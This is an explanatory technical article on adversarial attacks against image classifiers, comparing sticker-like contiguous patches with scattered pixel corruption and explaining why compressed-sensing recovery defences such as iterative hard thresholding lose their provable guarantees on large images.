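# Contiguous corruption in adversarial robustness: why one damaged region is harder to undo than scattered pixels

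## Background: three ways to corrupt a limited number of pixels

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "banana" or "stop sign". An attacker can alter the picture to make the classifier return the wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and adversarial robustness is the field that studies these attacks and the defences against them. The best-known attacks change every pixel by an amount too small for a person to see. In contiguous corruption, the attacker completely overwrites one connected region, typically with a printed patch or sticker, and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Some defences provably restore an image after an attacker has changed a handful of pixels. Their proofs do not extend to a large patch on a large photograph, partly because the patch covers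 so many pixels and partly because those pixels are all in one place.

### The corrupted image as a sum

Write the clean image as a list x of n numbers, one per pixel, so that a square greyscale image with d pixels along each side has n = d². The attacker turns it into

y = x + e,

where e is the corruption. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, set the problem up this way and assume that at most t entries of e differ from zero. The positions of those entries form the support of the corruption. The limit t is the L0 budget, after the L0 "norm", which simply counts nonzero entries. Each entry may be as large as the attacker likes. Overwriting a pixel also fits the formula: putting the value v in place of xᵢ means choosing eᵢ = v − xᵢ.

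The three threat models, or descriptions of what the attacker can do, differ in where the changed pixels may lie. In scattered corruption, the changed pixels fall at random or evenly over the picture, with no large cluster. In worst-case sparse corruption, the attacker picks any t pixels, clustered or not. In contiguous corruption, the attacker may choose the place, but all the changed pixels must lie in one connected region, such as a square or a disc.

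Every contiguous corruption of t pixels is also a worst-case sparse corruption of t pixels, so a defence that provably works against every choice of t pixels also works against every patch of up to t pixels. A guarantee for random supports does not carry over to patches, because it normally holds only with high probability, and an attacker with a sticker can deliberately choose a support where it fails. For example, nine pixels drawn at random from a 28 × 28 image form a 3 × 3 square about twice in a billion billion draws, so a defence could fail on every such square and still appear perfect when tested on randomly placed corruption.

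A contiguous attack is never harder to undo than the worst-case attack with the same budget, because the worst case is chosen from all attacks with that budget, including contiguous ones. It can be harder to undo than scattered corruption of equally many pixels. It can also be harder for a particular method that ignores where the pixels lie, even though knowing that the damage is in one piece gives a defender some information. The comparison has to hold t fixed, because comparing a patch of 5,000 pixels with a scatter of 30 mixes the effect of position with the effect of number.

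### Scattered noise and well-chosen pixels

Impulse noise, the black and white specks also known as salt-and-pepper noise, is a common form of scattered corruption. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) tests an artificial version by swapping randomly chosen pixels in CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. With 26% of the pixels swapped, the most robust of three networks still classified 63.1% of the images correctly, while the least robust classified 15.4% correctly.

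An attacker who chooses which pixels to change needs far fewer of them. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). The attack computes the Jacobian, a table of derivatives showing how strongly each pixel pushes each of the network's outputs up or down. It then changes the pixels that most push the network toward the wrong label, and repeats. On MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, JSMA produced the attacker's chosen wrong label in 97.10% of attempts while changing an average of 4.02% of the input, or about 32 pixels.

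The L0 attack in Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) works in the opposite direction. It starts with every pixel open to change, finds a successful attack, freezes the pixel that contributes least, and repeats until no attack succeeds with the remaining pixels. To produce a chosen wrong label, it needed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, where two versions of JSMA needed between 45 and 110. On ImageNet photographs of 299 × 299 pixels, it needed an average of 48 pixels to produce any wrong label, 410 for a randomly chosen one, and 5,200 for the label the network rated least likely. "Few-pixel attack" is therefore a loose name, since the number of pixels needed depends a good deal on which label the attacker wants. The count also depends on the convention used. JSMA counts each colour channel separately, so one fully recoloured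 pixel counts as three changes. Carlini and Wagner do not think this is a meaningful threat model, though they compared the attacks under both conventions.

Some attacks change even fewer pixels. One in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) changed 2.62 pixels on average on CIFAR-10, and Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed only one in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. Their method keeps 400 candidates, each a position and a colour, and recombines them for up to 100 rounds, guided only by the probabilities that the network returns. It fooled three networks on 22.6% to 35.2% of the original CIFAR-10 images, and one older network on 16.04% of ImageNet images. A single pixel is also a connected region, so contiguous and worst-case corruption are the same at t = 1.

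### Patches, spectacles and stickers

The standard contiguous attack is the "toaster" patch from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). Brown and colleagues pasted a candidate patch onto many images at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted its colours to raise the average probability of the label "toaster". The finished patch does not depend on the scene. When they printed it and laid it on a table beside a banana, the network's classification changed from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%.

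Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, showed that a smaller region can do when the attack need not survive printing. They describe the patched image with a mask m, which is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere:

y = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and δ is the content of the patch. In the notation above, e = m ⊙ (δ − x). Their mask was a 42 × 42 square near a corner of a 299 × 299 photograph, away from the main object. With pixel values free to leave the normal brightness range, the attack reached the chosen label with at least 90% confidence in 79% of the configurations tried. Such a patch was brittle, and moving it by a single pixel brought the old label back. Training over many images and positions cured that. Patches made in this way, with ordinary pixel values, produced the chosen label on 74.1% of unseen test images.

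Attackers have also used wearable and roadside versions. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed coloured spectacle frames that covered about 6.5% of a face image. The face recognition system identified one wearer as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of the images. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and their classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. Those stickers were separate, so they corrupted several regions. Their attack on a microwave oven fits the one-region model better, because a single sticker caused a classifier to label the oven a "phone" in 90% of the test conditions.

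| Source | Attack | Image size | Pixels changed | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | one pixel | 32 × 32 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner | L0 attack, chosen label | 28 × 28 | 16 | 2.0% |
| Papernot and colleagues | JSMA, chosen label | 28 × 28 | about 32 | 4.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | L0 attack, any wrong label | 299 × 299 | 48 | 0.05% |
| Karmon and colleagues | square patch | 299 × 299 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
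| Sharif and colleagues | spectacle frames | 224 × 224 | about 3,300 | 6.5% |
| Bafna and colleagues | toaster patch, 80 pixels across | 224 × 224 | about 5,000 | 10% |

Percentages are misleading here without pixel counts. JSMA changes a larger share of a small digit image than the square patch covers of a photograph, but it changes only 32 pixels, compared with 1,764 for the square. Some patch experiments cover a larger share of the image. Hayes tests regions from 2% to 25% in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*.

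Physical attacks usually corrupt one connected region, partly because a solid object in front of a camera covers neighbouring pixels. The attacker can usually alter a sign but not the background behind it, which, as Eykholt and colleagues point out, changes with the viewpoint. The camera also has to detect the change from varying distances, and an isolated speck may be lost. Sharif and colleagues add that cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately, so they made their eyeglass frames favour smooth patterns. In their tests, printing and scanning shifted each pixel by 22.9 on average, while their invisible all-over attack relied on changes averaging 1.7. There are exceptions to the single region. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), for example, describes a sticker for the camera itself, with separate dots.

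Patches still work on many networks. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) applied ready-made patches to ImageNet photographs, and the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, fell from 76.08% to 29.78%. The accuracy of ViT-B/16, a newer transformer, fell only from 85.10% to 82.68%. But the patches had been tuned against ResNet-18 and two other convolutional networks, so the result is weak evidence about how a patch made for the transformer would perform. Adding impulse noise on top of the patches reduced accuracy to 1.64% for ResNet-18 and 62.84% for ViT-B/16. The comparison doesn't include noise alone, so it is unclear how much of the further drop comes from the combination. Patch attacks are not limited to classifiers; *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defence, lists attacks on object detection and network traffic analysis.

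### Images as sums of waves

To undo a corruption without knowing where it is, a defender needs a property that clean images have and corrupted ones lack. The provable methods use the fact that natural images are simple when written as sums of waves.

The discrete cosine transform writes a row of eight pixels as a weighted sum of eight fixed patterns: a constant level, a slow fall from one end to the other, and six increasingly fast ripples. The weights are the frequency coefficients. The eight pixels and eight coefficients determine each other, so the transform loses no information. For a whole image, the patterns vary both horizontally and vertically, and n pixels need n patterns. In symbols, x̂ = Fx, where x lists the pixels, x̂ lists the coefficients, and the matrix F contains the patterns. The Fourier transform uses slightly different waves, and either set of patterns is called a frequency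 basis.

If the eight pixels brighten steadily from 1 to 8 in steps of 1, two of the eight frequency coefficients carry 99.8% of the energy (the sum of squares), and the other six are zero or close to it. If instead every pixel is black except the fourth, all eight coefficients are nonzero, and the largest two hold only 45% of the energy. Smooth content is therefore concentrated in a few frequency coefficients even though it covers many pixels, and the opposite is true of an isolated speck.

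Most of a natural photograph is surfaces whose colour changes gradually, so a few large coefficients describe most of it, while edges and fine texture add many small ones. JPEG compression relies on this by storing the large coefficients and discarding or coarsening the small ones. An image is k-sparse if k nonzero coefficients describe it exactly. Real images are only approximately k-sparse. Bafna and colleagues call an image (k, ε)-sparse when the part outside its k largest coefficients has a length at most ε times that of the whole image, where length is the square root of the energy. When they trained a network on MNIST digits reduced to 40 of their 784 coefficients, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

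### Recovery, detection and certification

A defender can aim for recovery, detection or localisation. Recovery means computing a close copy of the clean image x, or at least of its k largest frequency coefficients, from the corrupted image y. Bafna and colleagues do this with iterative hard thresholding, an algorithm that alternately re-estimates the image and the corruption. Detection means only deciding whether somebody has tampered with the image, which is enough if the system can reject the image or call a human. Localisation means also finding where the damage is. This does not reveal what was underneath the bad pixels, but a defender can blank out the region or fill it in from its surroundings, and the classifier may then get the label right. For the toaster patch, Bafna and colleagues considered recovery out of reach and searched for the patch's location instead.

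A result is certified if somebody has proved it, for a given image, against every attack within a stated threat model. An accuracy figure against JSMA or the toaster patch measures performance against those attacks only, and a cleverer attacker may do better. A recovery theorem bounds the distance between the restored image and the clean one, but does not guarantee that a classifier will label the restored image correctly. Bafna and colleagues concede that some adversarial examples may lie within that distance, so an attacker who knows the defence could try to steer the restored image onto one of them.

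## How an image is recovered when a few pixels are corrupted

Bafna and colleagues took their recovery method from compressed sensing, the branch of signal processing that reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. Many signals fit the same measurements, so recovery is impossible in general, but it becomes feasible when the signal is sparse. A corrupted image poses the same problem because the defender treats both the original image and the corruption as unknown. Together they make 2n unknown numbers, while the n pixel values give only n equations.

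### One equation, two unknowns

The clean image is x = F⁻¹x̂, where F⁻¹ turns frequency coefficients back into pixels. The sum y = x + e then becomes

y = F⁻¹x̂ + e = [F⁻¹ I] (x̂, e).

Here (x̂, e) is a list of 2n numbers, the frequency coefficients followed by the corruption. The matrix M = [F⁻¹ I] has n rows and 2n columns. Its left half converts the coefficients to pixels, and its right half, the identity matrix I, leaves the corruption unchanged.

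Infinitely many lists satisfy this equation. One has e = 0 and x̂ = Fy, which treats the corrupted picture as clean. Another has x̂ = 0 and e = y, which treats the true picture as black and everything visible in it as the attacker's work. The defender wants a list with at most k nonzero coefficients and at most t nonzero corruptions, which usually rules out both.

If two different lists of this kind gave the same y, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero coefficients and 2t nonzero corruptions, and M would turn it into zero. The sparse answer is therefore unique exactly when the list of zeros is the only list within those limits that M turns into zero. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives the same criterion for sparse signals in general, with two warnings. The first is that trying every possible set of nonzero positions takes far too long. For an MNIST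 digit with k = 40 and t = 30, there are more than 10¹²⁰ combinations of frequencies and pixels. The second is that uniqueness alone does not keep the answer close to the truth when the signal is only approximately sparse, as real images are. The defender therefore needs a faster search and a stronger property of M.

### Iterative hard thresholding

Hard thresholding keeps the largest entries of a list, in absolute value, and sets the others to zero. Write H_k for the operation that keeps k entries, so that H₂ turns (4, −7, 1) into (4, −7, 0). IHT starts with both estimates at zero. Each pass then computes

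new x̂ = H_k(F(y − old e)),

new e = H_t(y − F⁻¹(old x̂)).

The first line subtracts the estimated corruption from the picture, transforms the result into frequencies and keeps the k largest coefficients. The second line subtracts the estimated image from the picture and keeps the t largest differences, assuming that a pixel far from its estimated value is probably corrupted. Both lines use the estimates from the previous pass. After a set number of passes, the algorithm returns x̂. The defender must supply k and an upper limit t on the number of corrupted pixels, but doesn't need to know where those pixels are or how much they were changed.

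Take a row of eight pixels, all of brightness 5, and let the attacker add 8 to the fourth:

y = (5, 5, 5, 13, 5, 5, 5, 5).

In this example, k = 1 and t = 1. In the first pass, the estimated corruption is still zero, so the algorithm transforms y unchanged. The coefficient for the constant level is the largest, and keeping only that coefficient gives a flat picture at the average brightness, 6. The largest entry of y is the 13, so the algorithm treats the fourth pixel's whole value as corruption. In the second pass, the algorithm subtracts this 13 from the fourth pixel, which leaves a zero there and an average of 4.375. It also subtracts the first pass's flat picture from y, which leaves 7 at the fourth pixel and −1 everywhere else, so the new corruption estimate is 7.

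| Pass | Estimated brightness of the row | Estimated corruption of pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 13 |
| 2 | 4.375 | 7 |
| 3 | 5.125 | 8.625 |
| 4 | 4.922 | 7.875 |
| 5 | 5.016 | 8.078 |
| 6 | 4.990 | 7.984 |
| True value | 5 | 8 |

The estimates oscillate around the true values, and the error shrinks eightfold every two passes. If the attacker had blackened the pixel instead, the undamaged pixels would have been the brightest, so the first corruption estimate would have fallen on one of them. The second pass would have moved it to the fourth pixel.

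Compressing the corrupted picture once, as JPEG does, is no substitute. In this example it would have given 6, and a more extreme pixel would have moved the result further from the true value. Bafna and colleagues point out that in images, too, one pixel of enormous value spreads into the top k coefficients and ruins the compressed picture.

### The restricted isometry property

The eightfold rate comes from the small overlap between a flat picture and a single bright pixel. The overlap of two pictures is the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products after each picture is scaled to length 1. The flat picture then has the value 1/√8 at every pixel, and the other has the value 1 at one pixel and 0 elsewhere, so their overlap is 1/√8, or about 0.35. Each pass carries that fraction of the error in one estimate over into the other, so two passes multiply the error by 1/8.

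The general case needs a bound on the overlap between any picture made of k waves and any corruption of t pixels, and this bound depends on how widely each wave is spread over the pixels. Let c be a number such that every squared entry of F is at most c/n. A small c means that no wave has much of its energy in any one pixel. For the Fourier transform, c = 1. For the cosine transform, c = 2 if it treats the image as one long row of pixels, and c = 4 if it uses waves that vary both horizontally and vertically.

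Let u be a list of coefficients with at most k nonzero entries, and write ‖u‖ for its length. Each pixel of the picture F⁻¹u is a sum of at most k terms, and each term is at most √(c/n) times the size of one coefficient. The sizes of k numbers add up to at most √k times their length (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

|any pixel of F⁻¹u| ≤ √(ck/n) ‖u‖.

Bafna and colleagues call this an uncertainty principle. A picture made of few waves cannot have a tall spike anywhere. Now multiply F⁻¹u by a corruption e with at most t nonzero entries and add up the products. The sizes of those t entries add up to at most √t ‖e‖, which gives

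|⟨F⁻¹u, e⟩| ≤ √(ckt/n) ‖u‖ ‖e‖,

where the angle brackets stand for the sum of products.

The property that compressed sensing asks of M follows in two lines. M has the restricted isometry property, or RIP, with constant δ if

(1 − δ) ‖v‖² ≤ ‖Mv‖² ≤ (1 + δ) ‖v‖²

for every stacked list v = (u, e) in which u has at most k nonzero entries and e at most t. An isometry preserves lengths. M cannot preserve all of them, since it squeezes 2n numbers into n, but it can come close on this restricted set. Because F⁻¹ preserves length,

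‖Mv‖² = ‖F⁻¹u + e‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖e‖² + 2⟨F⁻¹u, e⟩.

The first two terms add up to ‖v‖². The third is at most 2√(ckt/n) ‖u‖ ‖e‖ in absolute value, and 2‖u‖ ‖e‖ is at most ‖u‖² + ‖e‖². So M has the property with δ = √(ckt/n).

*Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* (Dhaliwal and Hambrook, 2019) establishes the same constant differently, using the eigenvalues of the matrix. Its proof is preferable to the original, which contains a mistake. In proving the upper half of the inequality, Bafna and colleagues set ‖x̂‖ + ‖e‖ equal to the length of the stacked list. But if both parts have length 1, for example, their lengths add up to 2, while the stacked list has length √2. The inequality still holds, because the overlap bound proves both halves.

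Uniqueness also follows. For lists with 2k and 2t nonzero entries, the constant is 2√(ckt/n), and if this is below 1, M cannot turn such a list into zero.

### The recovery theorem

Write x̂_k for the k largest coefficients of the clean image and call the rest, x̂ − x̂_k, the tail. Dhaliwal and Hambrook prove that if 27ckt/n is below 1, then after T passes of IHT

‖estimate − x̂_k‖ ≤ ρᵀ √(‖x̂_k‖² + ‖e‖²) + τ ‖tail‖,

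with ρ = √(27ckt/n) and τ = √3 · √(1 + 2√(ckt/n)) / (1 − ρ).

The proof treats the tail as small extra noise added to an exactly sparse problem. In each pass, it compares the truth, the old estimate and the new estimate, which together involve at most 3k frequencies and 3t pixels. On lists of that size, M has the RIP with constant 3√(ckt/n), so before thresholding, a pass leaves only about that fraction of the old error. Thresholding can pick the wrong entries, which enlarges the error by a factor of at most √3. The product of these two factors is ρ = √3 · 3√(ckt/n). If ρ is below 1, the error shrinks with every pass until only the tail's contribution remains.

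The first term of the bound shrinks quickly with each pass. The attacker can enlarge it by making the bad pixels more extreme, but the number of passes needed grows only with the logarithm of the corruption, so making a pixel a thousand times brighter adds a few passes and does not reduce accuracy. More passes do not shrink the second term. It is zero for an exactly k-sparse image, which IHT recovers perfectly in the limit, but real images always have some tail. The guarantee for them can be weak even when the condition is comfortably met. When ckt/n is 1/108, for instance, ρ is 1/2 and τ is about 3.8, so an image whose tail is a tenth of its total length can come back with an error of up to 38% of that length.

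The theorem in the 2018 paper is stronger. It bounds the error in each coefficient by a constant times √(t/n) ‖tail‖, and the total error by a constant times √(kt/n) ‖tail‖. The total error would then become negligible relative to the tail on large images, provided t stayed small compared with n/k. Dhaliwal and Hambrook point out that the theorem omits a condition its proof needs, t = O(n/k), which means that t is at most a fixed multiple of n/k. Without this condition, the algorithm may not converge.

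The stronger bound also needs a condition that neither paper states. Its proof shows that every coefficient is nearly right just before the last thresholding, and assumes that the k largest are still nearly right after it. Suppose k = 1 and the clean image's two largest coefficients are 10 and 9.9. If a small leftover error lowers the first by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, the algorithm keeps the second and discards the first, and the error in the first coefficient jumps from 0.1 to 10. The bound holds if the gap between the k-th coefficient and the next is more than twice the leftover error. Near-ties damage the picture less than this jump suggests, because either coefficient approximates the clean image about equally well. The weaker bound of Dhaliwal and Hambrook holds without the condition, because in a near-tie the tail contains a coefficient of almost the same size, which already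 makes the bound large.

The proof covers few cases once its constants are made explicit. On a 28 × 28 image, the condition 27ckt/n < 1 limits the product kt to 7 when c = 4 and to 14 when c = 2. Seven coefficients and one bad pixel would satisfy it, but seven coefficients are too few to read a digit with much confidence. Dhaliwal and Hambrook give a second bound that requires only 8ckt/n < 1, which lets the product be about three times larger. But its error includes a term proportional to ‖e‖, so the attacker can weaken the bound by making the bad pixels more extreme.

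IHT recovers images far more accurately than the proof guarantees. Dhaliwal and Hambrook corrupted up to three randomly chosen pixels in each of 500 images per dataset, keeping four or five coefficients. The error averaged 0.19 on MNIST and 0.27 on CIFAR-10, less than a fiftieth of their sharper bound. However, the corrupted pixels were scattered and had random values, so this was a mild test of a worst-case bound.

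### Results on small images

To turn recovery into a defence, Bafna and colleagues trained a network only on compressed images, each rebuilt from the k largest coefficients of its two-dimensional cosine transform. They used k = 40 for MNIST and k = 35 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of clothing. At test time, IHT estimates those coefficients from the corrupted image, the inverse transform turns them back into pixels, and the network classifies the result. Training on compressed images matters because IHT produces only compressed images. This training reduced accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by less than 2.5 percentage points.

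On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was 88.5% on clean images, 24.8% after JSMA changed 30 pixels, and 83.1% after those images were corrected. With 55 pixels changed, accuracy after correction was only slightly lower, at 80.2%. The loss was larger on MNIST, where accuracy fell from 98.7% on clean images to 77.7% on corrected images with 55 pixels changed.

The number of pixels the Carlini–Wagner attack changes varies from image to image. Bafna and colleagues gave the correction algorithm the exact number for each image, which a real defender would not know. The attack reduced accuracy to zero on both datasets. Correction restored it to 85.7% on Fashion-MNIST, close to the clean 87.8%, but only to 72.8% on MNIST. The number of changed pixels can't fully explain the MNIST result, because accuracy after correction was 93.5% when JSMA changed 15 pixels, and the Carlini–Wagner attack needs about as many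 on such digits. Which pixels the attacker changes, and to what values, evidently matters a good deal.

Dhaliwal and Hambrook repeated these tests with other networks, trained on original and compressed images together, and added CIFAR-10.

| Source | Images | Attack | Pixels (t) | Clean | Attacked | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bafna and colleagues | MNIST | JSMA | 30 | 98.7% | 41.0% | 86.1% |
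| Bafna and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | JSMA | 30 | 88.5% | 24.8% | 83.1% |
| Bafna and colleagues | MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | varies | 99.0% | 0.0% | 72.8% |
| Bafna and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | varies | 87.8% | 0.0% | 85.7% |
| Dhaliwal and Hambrook | MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 15 on average | 98.8% | 0.9% | 84.2% |
| Dhaliwal and Hambrook | Fashion-MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 16 on average | 91.8% | 5.3% | 84.1% |
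| Dhaliwal and Hambrook | CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 18 on average | 84.9% | 8.7% | 83.0% |
| Dhaliwal and Hambrook | CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 34 on average | 84.9% | 2.7% | 63.2% |
| Dhaliwal and Hambrook | CIFAR-10, enlarged | one pixel | 1 | 77.4% | 0.0% | 71.8% |

They also tried basis pursuit, which looks for the list whose entries have the smallest total size instead of the sparsest list. This problem is convex, so standard solvers can find the optimum. Basis pursuit was slower than IHT on larger images and usually less accurate. On MNIST under the Carlini–Wagner attack, it restored only 55.9%. The exception was JSMA on CIFAR-10, where basis pursuit restored 67.3% and IHT restored 63.2%.

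The one-pixel experiment is the only one of these that Dhaliwal and Hambrook designed to fall within the theorem. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 × 32 to 125 × 125 pixels before the attack and kept 275 coefficients in each colour channel. With one bad pixel per channel and c = 2, 27ckt/n is 0.95, which just meets the theorem's condition. With the two-dimensional cosine transform, where c = 4, it would be 1.9, which does not. Enlarging also helps the defender because it adds smooth pixels without adding detail, and the attacker can then change only one pixel in 15,625. A real attacker might instead change one pixel of the original small file, which enlargement would turn into a corrupted blob of about 15 pixels.

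All the other rows lie far outside the guarantee. For example, when k = 40 and t = 30, kt is 1,200, but the proof allows at most 7. Dhaliwal and Hambrook suspect that M nearly preserves the length of most sparse lists, even when it does not do so for every one. If they are right, the good results apply to typical corruption, and an attacker who knows the defence can look for exceptions.

### Attacks designed around the defence

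A referee raised this worry before the paper appeared. NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, published three reviews of it. Reviewer 3 praised the use of compressed sensing but objected that a close copy of the clean image may still be adversarial, and that an attacker who knew the algorithm might exploit whatever it leaves behind. The reviewer still held this view after reading the author response. Reviewer 1 asked whether, because the algorithm always gives the same output for the same input, an attacker could design an image that it would "correct" into an adversarial one.

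In the published paper, Bafna and colleagues propose starting IHT from random estimates instead of zeros, so that the attacker cannot predict the restored image exactly. They expect few adversarial examples to lie within the recovery error, so the attacker would probably miss them. The guarantee still holds because it does not depend on the starting point. They did not use random starts in their experiments. They thought it unclear how anyone would mount such an attack, because the defence was "non-differentiable", meaning that the attacker could not use derivatives to see how a change in the input affects the output.

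The random start is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Once two runs settle on the same k frequencies and the same t pixels, each pass is a linear step. As long as ckt/n is below 1, the difference between the runs then shrinks toward zero, and both end at the same image. In the eight-pixel row, every start that leads to the flat pattern and the fourth pixel ends at a brightness of 5. The random start affects the result only if different starts lead to different choices or the defender stops early. The claim that there are few adversarial examples near the clean image is also an unproven assumption.

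Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen published defences, including this one, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, using attacks adapted to each. They noted that Bafna and colleagues had made their adversarial examples against the classifier alone and applied the correction afterwards, so the attacks were not designed to defeat the correction. They also doubted the reported accuracy of over 75% with 55 pixels of an MNIST digit changed, because earlier work had found that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a digit differently.

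Using the defence's original code, they placed the correction step in front of the network as one more layer and ran the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack on the combination. The correction turned out to be differentiable. Thresholding selects entries, and the output varies smoothly with the input as long as a small change in the input does not alter the selection. On MNIST the attack succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network, so the defence gave no measurable protection against an attacker who knows about it.

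This does not refute the theorem, since 15 bad pixels and 40 coefficients are far beyond its condition. The result also leaves open whether Reviewer 3 had the right diagnosis. The restored images may have been poor copies of the clean ones, or good copies that happened to be adversarial, and Tramèr and colleagues did not distinguish between the two. They also do not report a test with random starts. A random start would probably have increased the computation needed for the attack more than it changed the outcome, because a standard method for attacking randomised defences averages the derivatives over many random draws.

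Later defences in this line have mostly moved away from a few badly corrupted pixels. In *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images*, Gupta, Chattopadhyay and Yadav (2021) built a system that tries several recovery algorithms and learns from the leftover error which one suits the attack. They repeat the argument for random starts and add that choosing the algorithm at random makes the defence harder to reverse-engineer. But they tested it only with ready-made attacks on the classifier. After correction, accuracy on MNIST was 99.75% under one strong attack, compared with 98.45% on clean images. Although the two figures come from different samples, the higher accuracy under attack probably means that the attack was not designed to defeat this defence.

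Peck and Goossens (2024), in *Robust width*, took the criticism more seriously. They cite the earlier overestimates of robustness and attacked the classifier and the recovery step together. They also replaced the RIP with a weaker requirement, the robust width property, which roughly means that the measurement matrix may shrink a signal strongly only if that signal is far from sparse. On ImageNet photographs in which the attacker could change every pixel by up to 4/255 of the brightness range, their best network kept 53.47% accuracy, compared with 59.56% for the best specially trained network they tested. This result does not carry over to stickers or specks, where the attacker can change only a limited number of pixels but can set them to any value.

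Peck and Goossens's certificate can prove an improvement over the undefended classifier only if α, a parameter of the measurement matrix, is above 2. For the random Fourier matrices they use, the result they rely on establishes the property only for α below 1/3. They acknowledge the need for α above 2 and leave open whether better theory could lower this threshold, so for now the evidence that their defence is robust comes from the experiments.

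## Why the guarantee runs out on large images

The recovery theorem covers k frequency coefficients and t corrupted pixels only if 27ckt/n is below 1. No transform has c below 1, so kt must be below n/27 even in the best case.

### The numbers for a photograph

Classifiers trained on ImageNet commonly take images of 224 × 224 pixels, so n = 50,176 and kt can be at most 1,858. Bafna and colleagues report that the toaster patch works only when it is about 80 pixels across, and a disc of that width covers about 5,027 pixels. Even if the defender wants to recover only a single wave (k = 1), 27kt/n is about 2.7, so the condition fails.

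| Coefficients to recover (k) | Share of all coefficients | Bad pixels allowed, c = 1 | Bad pixels allowed, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 1,858 | 464 |
| 40 | 0.08% | 46 | 11 |
| 275 | 0.5% | 6 | 1 |
| 1,858 | 3.7% | 1 | 0 |
| 6,272 | 12.5% | 0 | 0 |

The last column is for the two-dimensional cosine transform, which the experiments used. Even when a smaller patch satisfies the condition, the guarantee may not help the defender. The square patch of Karmon and colleagues covers 1,764 pixels of a 299 × 299 photograph, where the limit on kt is 3,311. With t = 1,764, the theorem covers only k = 1, so the restored image would be a single wave, most likely a uniform grey.

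The looser condition of Dhaliwal and Hambrook, 8ckt/n < 1, admits the toaster patch at k = 1, where 8kt/n is 0.80. But the error bound is then 19 times the sum of the tail and the length of the corruption, and replacing the whole image with a black square would usually give a smaller error than that.

### The same condition fails on handwritten digits

An image may still be recoverable when the guarantee doesn't cover it. On MNIST, n is 784 and the limit on kt is 29. With k = 40, one corrupted pixel already breaks the condition, because 27 × 40/784 is 1.38. Correction still helped when many more pixels were corrupted. When JSMA, an attack not aimed at the correction step, changed 10 pixels, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 83.9%, and correction brought it back to 95.3%. With 20 pixels changed, correction raised accuracy from 57.5% to 90.8%, although kt was 800, more than 27 times the limit.

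The proof gives a pessimistic bound because it must cover every set of k waves and every set of t pixels, including sets where all the waves peak at exactly the corrupted pixels. Real images involve a much narrower range of sets because their large coefficients cluster at coarse scales. *On the absence of the RIP in real-world applications of compressed sensing* (2014) points out that the traditional restricted isometry property does not account for this structure.

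A better proof could improve on the factor 27, but it could not remove the limit. Brightening every seventh column of a black 224 × 224 picture, starting with the fourth, produces 32 bright lines that cover 7,168 pixels. The cosine transform describes this picture with only four coefficients, because four of its waves add up on those columns and cancel everywhere else. Adding two of these waves to one copy of a plain grey picture and subtracting the other two from a second copy produces two pictures whose difference is the sum of all four waves. The two pictures therefore differ only on the lines.

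Suppose an attacker starts from the first copy and gives the 16 lines on the left the values they have in the second. Starting from the second copy and giving the 16 lines on the right their values from the first produces the same picture. Nobody can tell which copy was the original, even though each consists of at most three waves and the attacker changed only 3,584 pixels. Therefore, even for images this simple, no method can guarantee to undo every corruption of up to 5,027 pixels, the toaster patch's budget. This example doesn't show whether the patch itself can be undone, because the attacker here needed thin lines spread over half the picture.

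The same construction works on a 28 × 28 image with a grid of 16 dots. Eight changed pixels are enough to make two pictures indistinguishable, even though each contains at most nine waves, well within k = 40. So no theorem covering all images and all choices of pixels could have predicted the good MNIST results with 20 changed pixels. Those results must depend on which digits were used and which pixels were changed.

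### A fixed share of the image or a fixed number of pixels

A sticker that fills a tenth of the view fills a tenth of the picture whatever the camera. If the patch covers a fraction f of the image, then t = fn, and the condition becomes

27ckfn/n = 27ckf < 1.

The image size cancels, so k must be below a fixed cap of 1/(27cf). With c = 1 and a patch covering 10% of the image (f = 10%), the cap is 0.37, so no k qualifies. At the same c, the patch must cover less than 3.7% of the image for the guarantee to apply to even one coefficient, and less than about 0.09% for it to apply to 40. Higher resolution doesn't raise the cap, because the extra pixels are corrupted in the same proportion.

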